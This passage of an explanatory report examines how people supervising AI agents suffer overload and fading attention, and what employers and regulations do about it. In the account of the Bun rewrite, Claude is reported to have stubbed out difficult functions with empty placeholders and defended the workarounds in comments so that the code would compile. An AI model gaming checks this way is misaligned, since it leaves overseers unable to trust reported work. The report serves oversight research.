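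The study also estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of the text. Much of it records intermediate steps that nobody needs to read in full, but the engineer still has to decide which parts to read.

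Agents do not always help with that choice. One engineer complained that they raise trivial requests and emergencies with the same urgency. Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about how systems fail, attributes this to the agents' poor understanding of what the person is doing.

Agents spent 80 percent of elapsed session time waiting for a person. Severe overload could produce this figure, but so could an agent that works for two minutes and then waits eight while its user is in a meeting. Hochstein notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

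Anthropic's staff are far from typical. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed use of OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, and found that just over 10 percent of users managed three or more agents simultaneously at some point in a week. Most users are therefore not in the position of the supervisor with eight agents, although the number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

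### What one engineer read of a million lines

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in detail the supervision of automated work too large to read in full. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. In May 2026 he used Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. The work took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, and added more than a million lines.

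Reading a million lines at five seconds a line takes about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks, but there are only 264 hours in 11 days. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

Sumner concentrated on the process. Before the translation began, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to convert common patterns from one language to the other. He read the resulting guide and a second file that recorded how long each piece of data should stay in memory. He tried the method on three files before applying it to the rest. For most of the 11 days, he monitored the work, read samples of the output, and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

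Other copies of Claude reviewed the code line by line. At least two examined each change without seeing the reasoning behind it, and they were told to assume the change was wrong. One reviewer found that new code, which had compiled without errors and looked plausible, released a piece of memory while another part of the program was still using it.

The last safeguard was Bun's existing test suite, which has about a million assertions. The tests did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so they could check the new version against the old one's behaviour. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

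Sumner did catch faults that automation had introduced. When he asked for code that would compile, Claude started replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders and adding long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. By recognising the pattern, one person could correct a fault in many files without finding every instance.

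The method relies on unusually good tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, silent faults passed the automatic test, and people missed most of them. A translation is easier to test than most work because the old program defines the right answer. The compliance officer has no old version of each report to compare with the new one. Reviewers based on the same model may also miss the same faults. A successful engineer's account of a project cannot include faults that the engineer, the reviewers and the tests all missed.

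### Alerts in clinics and security centres

"Approval fatigue" can mean that people approve too readily because they have too much to consider, or because they have seen the same request too often. Doctors have a similar problem with alerts, and Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) compared the two explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They analysed electronic records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 primary care clinicians, whose software warned them about risky prescriptions and reminded them of recommended care, such as tests that were due.

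If overload was the cause, clinicians should have accepted fewer alerts when they had more patients, more complicated patients, or more alerts that contained no new information. Habituation should have made acceptance of a newly introduced alert peak early and then decline.

The results suggested that overload came from the number of reminders per visit and how often they were repeated. Clinicians with more patients or visits were no less likely to accept alerts, but each additional reminder in the same visit reduced the likelihood of acceptance by 30 percent. If that reduction compounds, three extra reminders leave only about a third of the original likelihood. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-point increase in the percentage of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

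This suggests that, for the compliance officer, ten warnings on one report may do more harm than ten extra reports with one warning each. It also counts against the idea that people inevitably stop responding to alerts over months, though these clinicians were busy and saw alerts regularly, unlike someone watching a screen that rarely shows one.

The base-rate problem applies here too, because the researchers measured whether clinicians accepted alerts, not whether they should have. Some justified refusals would look like fatigue in the records. A doctor who had a good reason to decline a test in March will probably decline the same reminder in June. Visits that trigger many reminders may also involve patients with several illnesses, for whom it makes sense to postpone some of the recommended care.

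*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI on teams that watch for cyberattacks. The average team received 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67 percent of them, and considered 83 percent false. These figures show the volume of alerts more clearly than its effects. On those averages, about 760 alerts a day were real. Teams would miss about 510 of these if they ignored alerts at random, but far fewer if they had learned which kinds were harmless. Vectra AI sells tools for detecting attacks, so it has an interest in portraying existing alerts as unmanageable.

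Conklin and colleagues cite research reporting that 85 to 99.4 percent of hospital alarms are invalid and that intensive care nurses may face as many as 350 alarms per bed per day. Frequent false alarms measurably slow the response to real ones. Conklin and colleagues consider it rational to stop believing a display after a long history of false alarms, but catastrophic when a real one comes. Here inattention comes from too many signals rather than too few, and cutting false alarms would reduce both the number of signals and the disbelief.

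### Air France Flight 447

France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report on Air France Flight 447 in 2012. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

About three hours and 40 minutes after take-off, the aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, and the captain had just left the cockpit to rest. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the readings no longer agreed, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. One of the two co-pilots took the controls within seconds and raised the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the water less than four and a half minutes after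 the autopilot disconnected.

The co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, work out which instruments to trust, and interpret a series of warnings. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither of them mentioned it. At very low measured speeds, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The BEA concluded that surprise played a major part and that the crew probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was stalling.

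This supports the idea that one person can go from low to overwhelming demand within minutes. The evidence for vigilance decay is much weaker, because the co-pilots were discussing storms ahead, had just changed course slightly to avoid them, and noticed the disconnection immediately. The BEA found that they had no high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. A lack of skill may therefore explain more than a lack of attention, as Bainbridge would have expected. The overload also differed from the compliance officer's in that it lasted minutes instead of hours and came from an emergency rather than a pile of plausible reports.

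The crew had to work out what to do while the aircraft was falling, whereas a reader who knows about the ice can see it easily. The recorders preserved the pilots' words and the movements of the controls, but not what each pilot was looking at or thinking, so investigators had to infer why nobody responded to the stall warning. The pilots may not have heard it, may not have believed it, or may have thought they were flying too fast.

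Selection matters even more, because accident investigations start with flights that ended badly. The BEA reviewed at least a dozen other cases in which crews of similar aircraft temporarily lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising and landed safely. Many of those flights had presumably also been uneventful until then, so a quiet period followed by a sudden failure does not usually end in disaster. To find out whether the quiet period made the crew's response worse, researchers would have to compare it with the response of crews who had been busy before the same failure, as Saxby and colleagues did with drivers.

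### The Tempe test-car crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Once it detected the danger, it delayed its response by a second, a delay Uber had added to prevent hard braking for false alarms. Uber relied on the driver to handle such cases, but the driver received a warning only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

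Video from inside the car showed that the driver had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. The driver looked up about a second before the crash. In an interview with investigators, the driver reported having been monitoring the self-driving system's display. A questionnaire would have recorded that answer, and only the video and the phone's records contradicted it.

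The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency, which experiments had already linked to steady, reliable automation. The driver had covered the same route dozens of times. The NTSB also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers weakly and failing to counter complacency. Uber had put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave the whole job to one person.

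This accident resembles the officer's afternoon more closely than the other one does. A person with almost nothing to do stopped watching and missed a rare event that needed a response within seconds. There was no sign of a heavy workload earlier in the trip, so the crash provides no evidence that one burden leads to the other. Nor does it show that automation caused the distraction, because some people also look at their phones when they drive by hand. Cooper avoided that problem by randomly choosing days without automation.

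The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. That conclusion covers only one evening, and the severity of the crash is a poor measure of how unusual the driver's behaviour was, because the same glances at a phone on an empty road would have harmed nobody and led to no investigation. Uber's cars recorded their drivers on every trip, so the company could have checked a random sample of the video to learn how often drivers looked away when nothing happened, and whether they did so more after months on the same route. But the NTSB found that Uber had rarely reviewed the recordings.

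## Remedies, their tests and the rules that require them

The obvious remedies are to give the compliance officer fewer reports if the morning's forty are exhausting, and more work if the payments screen leaves the officer with nothing to do in the afternoon. Hallsworth's claim that the two burdens call for almost opposite responses rests on this reasoning. If the claim is right, an employer who treats one burden will tend to worsen the other.

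An employer can change how long each check takes, how often a check finds a fault, whether the supervisor does part of the job or only watches, and when in the day the work is done. These options are missing from the reasoning, which treats the amount of work as the only thing an employer can change.

### Giving supervisors less to check

The simplest remedy for overload is a cap on how many agents one person supervises. The 70 percent rule from drone research suggests a cap of three if each agent needs a six-minute check every half hour. If each agent needed a check only every two hours, the same cap would leave the supervisor idle for most of the day. A cap on hours spent checking would suit both jobs better.

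To find the right cap on supervisors' workload, an employer could randomly assign them different loads and compare how many known errors they catch. Employers cannot rely on accidents to identify a cap that is too high because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, review can deteriorate unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through.

Batching reduces interruptions but not the total amount of work. The agent completes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together, so the officer might make one decision about a customer's account instead of approving twelve separate lookups. This is only safe if the officer can still undo the steps. Showing twelve requests together may also be no better than showing them separately, since clinicians in Ancker's study accepted fewer reminders when many came in the same visit.

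The content of an approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

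Many coding tools now ask for approval less often. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve an action once or grant permission for a session or longer. The longer permissions save effort, but a tired person may grant one just to keep working. The paper suggests showing users how easily they could reverse an action and asking for extra confirmation when recovery would be difficult.

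### A trial of fewer approval requests

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned task. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond it.

One group decided on every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and asked the group about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

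| Method | Requests per person | Excessive actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on every action | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| AI filter | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

Standing rules led to fewer requests but gave less protection against excessive actions. After Yan included the time spent setting them, they saved little time, and that saving could be due to chance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the excessive actions came back to them for a decision. They approved two thirds of those, compared with 40 percent in the group that decided on every action.

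Part of that gap could be because the wariest people had already chosen "never" and so had fewer requests left to refuse. But this cannot explain the whole gap, since 60 percent of the excessive actions went ahead even when the total includes those the rules blocked. People who had set rules may have felt protected and read the requests less carefully.

The comparison has weaknesses. Yan later recruited additional people only for the standing-rules group, so assignment was not fully random. Some actions labeled excessive may have been welcome, since 88 percent of the people who decided on every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Eighteen requests in a session of about eleven minutes are too few to cause much fatigue, so the trial could have missed the main benefit of asking less often.

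The AI filter prevented most of the loss of protection. It also raised the share of requests shown to people that they should have refused from 39 to 70 percent. The prevalence effect suggests this should have made them more suspicious, but they blocked no larger a share than people who saw every request. Ten requests may be too few for anyone to notice the change.

An employer can also choose an AI that needs less review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. For 1,000 reports that each take six minutes to review, the difference is almost ten hours. The second system's errors were presumably easier to identify in advance, a property that average accuracy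 does not measure.

### Machine checks and 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an internal AI model, that reported progress on 372 mathematical problems. Even at one manuscript per working day, a specialist would need almost three years to read them all. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 percent came with code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the previous ones.

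The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three came with Lean code, but this is weak evidence for machine checking because all three withdrawals had one cause and more than half of all the manuscripts released had no code. A better reason to trust Lean is that it rejects a proof that depends on a wrong sign.

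Lean does not check whether the theorem in the code is the one in the paper. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version written for all natural numbers is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

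For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One manuscript contains a proof of Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that a manuscript "came with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covered its main result.

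Machine checking can still greatly reduce the amount people have to read. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The file that states the theorem depends on more than 250,000 lines of code, but only about 5,600 of them, or about 2 percent, contain definitions that a person has to check to know what the theorem means. Checking them takes an expert, and Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

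Somebody also has to run the check, which can take more computing power than they have. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean code for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician it asked to look at the code ran out of computer memory. Compiling it took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The compliance officer cannot hand over as much of the checking to a program. It can check whether the amounts and dates in a report match the account, but nobody has a formal definition of a suspicious customer. If the program removes most of the faulty reports, the officer will also encounter faults less often. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reports are faulty and the program catches 90. The officer then receives 910 reports, 10 of them faulty, so the prevalence of faults falls from 10 to about 1 percent.

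The officer will probably miss a larger share of these. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7 percent of targets that appeared half the time and 30 percent of targets that appeared 1 percent of the time. The program is still worthwhile, because at most 10 faults can get through with it, compared with 20 for an unaided officer who missed only a fifth. A remedy for overload can therefore improve the final result even if it makes the supervisor's job duller and the supervisor less effective.

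### Planting errors to keep faults from becoming rare

Airports make rare targets more common with a system called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test, and the airport records how many they catch. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose results fall below a minimum have to take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

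Planting images of threats in X-ray scans only works if the images look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images from a European airport. About a third contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Screeners at the airport caught 88 percent of the planted threats. They may catch fewer real ones, because a carefully hidden bomb is harder to find than a badly placed image.

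Planting targets is one of the few remedies that have reduced the prevalence effect in experiments. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people detect rare ones, but they also increased false alarms.

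Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the planted targets through the task instead. In one experiment, 32 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in a tenth of the displays. The students found 76 percent of the real targets when the task included 50 extra displays that always contained a target, and 68 percent when it did not. False alarms did not increase.

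The benefit did not extend to other kinds of target. In an experiment with 160 students, those who saw only one of the two letters in the planted displays became no better at finding the other. This may be because students looked first at the letters that resembled the planted targets and did not inspect more letters overall, as recordings of their eye movements showed. An officer who keeps finding planted errors in amounts may therefore get better at noticing wrong amounts but not at noticing a missing account.

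The cost depends on how rare real faults are. To raise the share of faulty items from p to q in a stream of N items, an employer has to add:

planted errors = N × (q − p) / (1 − q)

Suppose that one in 200 of the officer's reports is faulty and the bank wants the officer to encounter a fault in one report in ten. With 40 reports each morning, the bank must add about four faulty ones, which take another 25 minutes to check. Over five mornings, the officer would find about one real fault and 21 planted ones, and would reasonably assume that any given fault was a test. The same number of planted errors would be much less of a burden in the afternoon, when the officer has time to spare.

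Planted errors may also slow every other check. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested them as an alternative to having two people read each image. Volunteers looked for a faint target, and planting extra targets raised the prevalence from 4 to 44 percent. In the first experiment, people took 22.8 seconds to decide an image was clear when targets were planted, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. With planted targets, they tended to find more targets but raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity.

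Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. The result does not show that planted errors are useless, because only 14 people did the initial reading in each experiment and double reading is itself a remedy. Planted errors might be a cheaper substitute for a second reader at a bank with one officer.

Feedback on ordinary work could have the opposite effect from feedback on planted errors. In several experiments by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, 2026), people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they received feedback on every answer. Nearly all of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Robison's students benefited from seeing their scores, but signals were much more common in their task. An officer who sees a daily score of 99.5 percent may learn mainly that approving everything earns a high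 score.

### Giving supervisors more to do

In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy (1996) tested whether a short period of manual work improves monitoring afterwards. People steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel for three half-hour sessions while an automated system monitored the engines. Halfway through the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had been missing too many automation failures did so. The comparison groups had the automation on throughout.

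All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, the two groups that could be given the task back detected significantly more failures than the comparison groups. The experiment cannot show whether the manual work refreshed people's knowledge of the engine display, taught them not to neglect it, or broke the routine.

This experiment is strong evidence against a simple version of the argument for opposite remedies. The participants already had two other tasks, yet they monitored better after ten minutes of additional work. Since they were already busy, the improvement apparently came from a change in the kind of work they did.

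Investigating one account without AI each morning, though, takes the officer 30 minutes, as long as checking five reports. The bank has to assign those five to somebody else or accept shorter checks. If the officer did the investigation in the afternoon instead, there would still be time to check every report, but somebody else would have to watch the payments screen.

Another remedy is to have supervisors record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The officer could look at an account, write down whether it seems suspicious and only then open the recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this design with 199 participants, along with one that made people wait for the AI's advice and one that showed it only on request. Together, the three designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the lowest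 ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

These designs make each decision more demanding. Two minutes of independent judgement on each of forty reports would add 80 minutes to a four-hour morning, and a busy officer might write "probably fine" every time. An employer could instead ask for a prior judgement on a random tenth of the reports, which would take only eight minutes and still show how often the officer and the AI disagree.

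The simulator experiments suggest that extra tasks during a quiet watch have to stop when the system needs attention. Puzzles or quizzes may keep a supervisor awake, but many people would resent pointless work.

The officer's own reports would be a more useful extra task. If the bank moved ten of the forty to the afternoon, the officer would have eight minutes instead of six for each of the remaining thirty, and an hour's work to break up the quiet watch. This would relieve both burdens. The officer could not safely read reports and watch payments at once, so a colleague would have to take over the screen for that hour, or the system would have to hold doubtful payments until the officer returned. Hallsworth's remedies are much less opposed when one person has both burdens on the same day than when the burdens fall on two people with different jobs.

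### Breaks and rotation

A break is a suitable remedy whether attention fades from fatigue or from boredom, because it interrupts the work that causes either one. Half an hour of rest restored detection in Mackworth's clock test. *Cross-Modal Conflict Increases With Time-on-Task in a Temporal Discrimination Task* reports a small experiment in which people rated their fatigue higher as a long task went on and lower after a break.

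The best schedule is less clear. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* finds that research on how long people can work without a break often appears contradictory, possibly because the studies cover different kinds of work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* finds that experts reading mammograms mostly performed better as a session went on, and attributes this partly to their being able to look at an image for as long as they need. By the same reasoning, fixed breaks may matter more for the payments screen than for the reports.

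Breaks can make overload worse if the workload stays the same. Ten minutes of rest in every hour takes 40 minutes out of the officer's morning and leaves five minutes for each report instead of six. A useful break policy therefore also has to reduce the number of reports.

Rotation changes the task without reducing working time. If two officers swapped jobs every two hours, neither would spend four hours straight on reports or payments. Rotation could fail for someone who is exhausted, because watching for subtle frauds may be demanding too. People also need time after each swap to adjust to a sudden drop in workload and get a feel for a new process, so swapping every half hour might leave the officers constantly readjusting.

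### Adjusting the work to the supervisor's state

Automation could in principle take over work when a supervisor is overloaded and return it when their attention fades. The second group in the 1996 experiment worked this way, since only people who monitored poorly had to take over by hand. An employer copying this needs a reliable sign of when to intervene. Workload ratings gave little warning in Szalma and Teo's experiment, and the physiological measurements in *Looks Fine to Me* were not reliable either. Missed planted errors are a more direct sign, but they take time to accumulate.

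A different approach is to limit how often an AI system asks for help. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares a reviewer who receives five requests a day with one who receives five hundred. The second setup looks safer, but by the three-hundredth request the reviewer may be approving everything. Turan simulated this with a program that scores 125 actions by a coding agent for risk and sends those above a chosen score to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a capacity of C requests, after which reliability falls:

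reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never below 0.2

where n is the number of requests so far. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, 60 percent at the 45th, and 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through | If the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
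| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending every action to reviewers was worse than sending about two thirds of them. The high failure rates are partly due to a deliberately difficult set of actions. As Turan acknowledges, the shape of the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has yet fitted the formula to data from real people.

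The formula also leaves out vigilance decay. In the simulation, a reviewer with five requests a day is perfectly attentive, however long the gaps between them, and a tired reviewer never recovers with rest. If attention also faded when requests became rare, the best share could be higher. Turan excludes problems such as bank fraud, where the truth eventually comes out, so the bank could also compare the officer's past decisions with the AI's and rely on whichever was more accurate for each kind of payment.

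### Remedies against both burdens

| Remedy | Verification load | Vigilance decay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on hours of checking | Reduces it | Worse if the supervisor becomes idle | Indirect, from drone research |
| Batching | Reduces interruptions | Longer gaps between decisions | Indirect, from medical alerts |
| Standing permission rules | Fewer requests, no clear time saving | People blocked fewer excessive actions, though not over a long watch | One trial, not fully random |
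| Machine checks | Large reduction where a program can settle the question | The remaining faults become rarer | Lean proofs; experiments on rare targets |
| Planted errors | More items and slower checks | Better detection of similar faults | Several laboratory experiments |
| Periods of manual work | Adds work | Better monitoring afterwards | One simulator experiment |
| Extra tasks | Adds work | Helps before an emergency, harms if it competes with one | Simulator experiments |
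| Recording one's own judgement first | Adds time to each check | Less acceptance of wrong advice; effect over hours unknown | One experiment with related designs |
| Breaks | Relieves fatigue if the workload also falls | Restores detection | Laboratory experiments, mixed field evidence |
| Rotation | Helps if the next task is lighter | Relieves monotony | Indirect |
| Moving checks to quiet hours | Reduces the peak | Breaks up the watch, if somebody else covers it | Untested |
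| Automation that adapts to the supervisor | Can take work over | Can return work | One simulator experiment, one simulation |

The two columns conflict on caps, machine checks and planted errors. An employer can often reduce the conflict by using each remedy at a different time of day, for example machine checks on the morning's reports and planted errors in the afternoon's payments.

### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's inventory

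Mitchell and colleagues collected a wider range of measures and argue that employers and developers should combine several of them. They sort the measures into six groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording a judgement first, choosing when to see the AI's answer, questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" |
| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do alone, batch review, automatic checks before human review |
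| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times and rejections, planted errors, audits of past decisions |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI, practice in evaluating AI output, learning to notice one's own fading attention |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks, rotation, shared shifts for long or risky tasks |
| Role design | Competent reviewers, no personal benefit from approval, rewards for careful checking instead of volume |

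Strategic friction mostly adds to the supervisor's work, while decision design mostly reduces it, so an employer who adopted the whole list without setting priorities could increase the overload it is supposed to prevent. Role design instead changes supervisors' reasons for checking, as a bank would do if it stopped ranking officers by the number of reports they complete. This fits the cost-benefit accounts of attention.

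Some measures depend on the supervisor's alertness. A tired officer can answer a question about evidence by rote, and may not notice that it is time to rest. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation, separate roles, planted errors and audits keep working when the supervisor's judgement deteriorates. Employers should therefore probably start with these.

Monitoring how long people take is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could reuse the records to judge performance. Supervisors may also learn to satisfy the measure without checking the work. If the bank flags approvals made in under two minutes, the officer can open a report, wait and approve it unread.

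Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent needs permission to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. People in *Looks Fine to Me* did adapt somewhat, repairing more silent faults in the second half, but only after the researchers had shown them what they had missed. Supervisors who never learn what they missed have little to adapt to, which is a stronger reply than the comparison with search engines.

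Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations can mislead people and that no interface prevents fatigue after a long session. The mathematics manuscripts support the objection more than this reply suggests, because Lean can replace most of the reading instead of making it easier. But a person still has to decide whether the code states the right theorem, and most office work has no equivalent of Lean.

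The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated the necessary advances, that current rules still require oversight, and that training on people's approvals could reinforce the mistakes of tired reviewers. This answers the claim that oversight will soon be obsolete everywhere, but a narrower version of the objection is harder to dismiss. Checking every item is worth its cost only if:

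p × d × L > c

where p is the share of items with a fault, d the share of those faults that the supervisor catches, L the loss from a missed fault and c the cost of a check. Suppose that a check costs the bank $5 in wages, the officer catches 40 percent of faults and each missed fault costs $10,000. With one fault in 200, a check saves an average of $20. With one in 2,000 it saves $2, and the bank would do better to check only the riskiest reports. Oversight of individual decisions could therefore stop being worthwhile for routine work long before it does for decisions that can ruin or kill someone.

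### What the rules require

Many laws require a human supervisor, but few limit the demands placed on that person. The best-known requirement is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, interpret the output, intervene, and disregard or reverse a decision.

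Article 14 also requires that supervisors be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy, since the experiments on complacency and bias found that instructions did not prevent automation bias. The article does not limit how many decisions a person reviews or for how long, and it does not require breaks. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but this does not ensure that either of them is alert.

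These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The compliance officer might not benefit even then, because the Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for those that detect financial fraud.

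American rules vary by state. Since 2025, California law has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care under a health plan as medically unnecessary, so an AI tool cannot make that decision. The law does not limit how many cases that person handles in an hour, so a physician who signs hundreds of AI-drafted denials a day could formally comply.

California's privacy regulations go further in defining human involvement in an automated decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it would not meet this definition. But the regulations don't specify how much time the analysis needs, and they don't disqualify reviewers who are exhausted. Companies that already use automated systems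 for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply with the related duties.

Airport security rules deal with the supervisor's state much more directly. In the EU, screeners should not normally review an uninterrupted flow of X-ray images for more than 20 minutes, and must then spend at least 10 minutes away from the images. Nobody has to judge whether a screener is tired to apply this limit. It may be stricter than necessary, since *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* cites a study of 22 baggage screeners that found only limited evidence of a decline when the screeners controlled the timing themselves. The minimum score on planted threats adds a check on how well screeners detect them.

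ISO 10075, the international standard on mental workload, comes closest to covering both verification load and vigilance decay. It distinguishes mental fatigue from monotony and reduced vigilance, which it classes as "fatigue-like states". Mental fatigue depends on how intense and how long the earlier strain was, and people need time to recover from it. Fatigue-like states arise in situations with little variety and disappear quickly when the task or surroundings change.

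An employer could use this difference as a test. If the officer becomes alert as soon as a colleague brings a different task at four o'clock, the payments screen was probably too monotonous. If the officer still makes mistakes on the new task, the morning's reports may have tired the officer, who needs rest. The standard also includes guidance on designing work to avoid each state, but it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.
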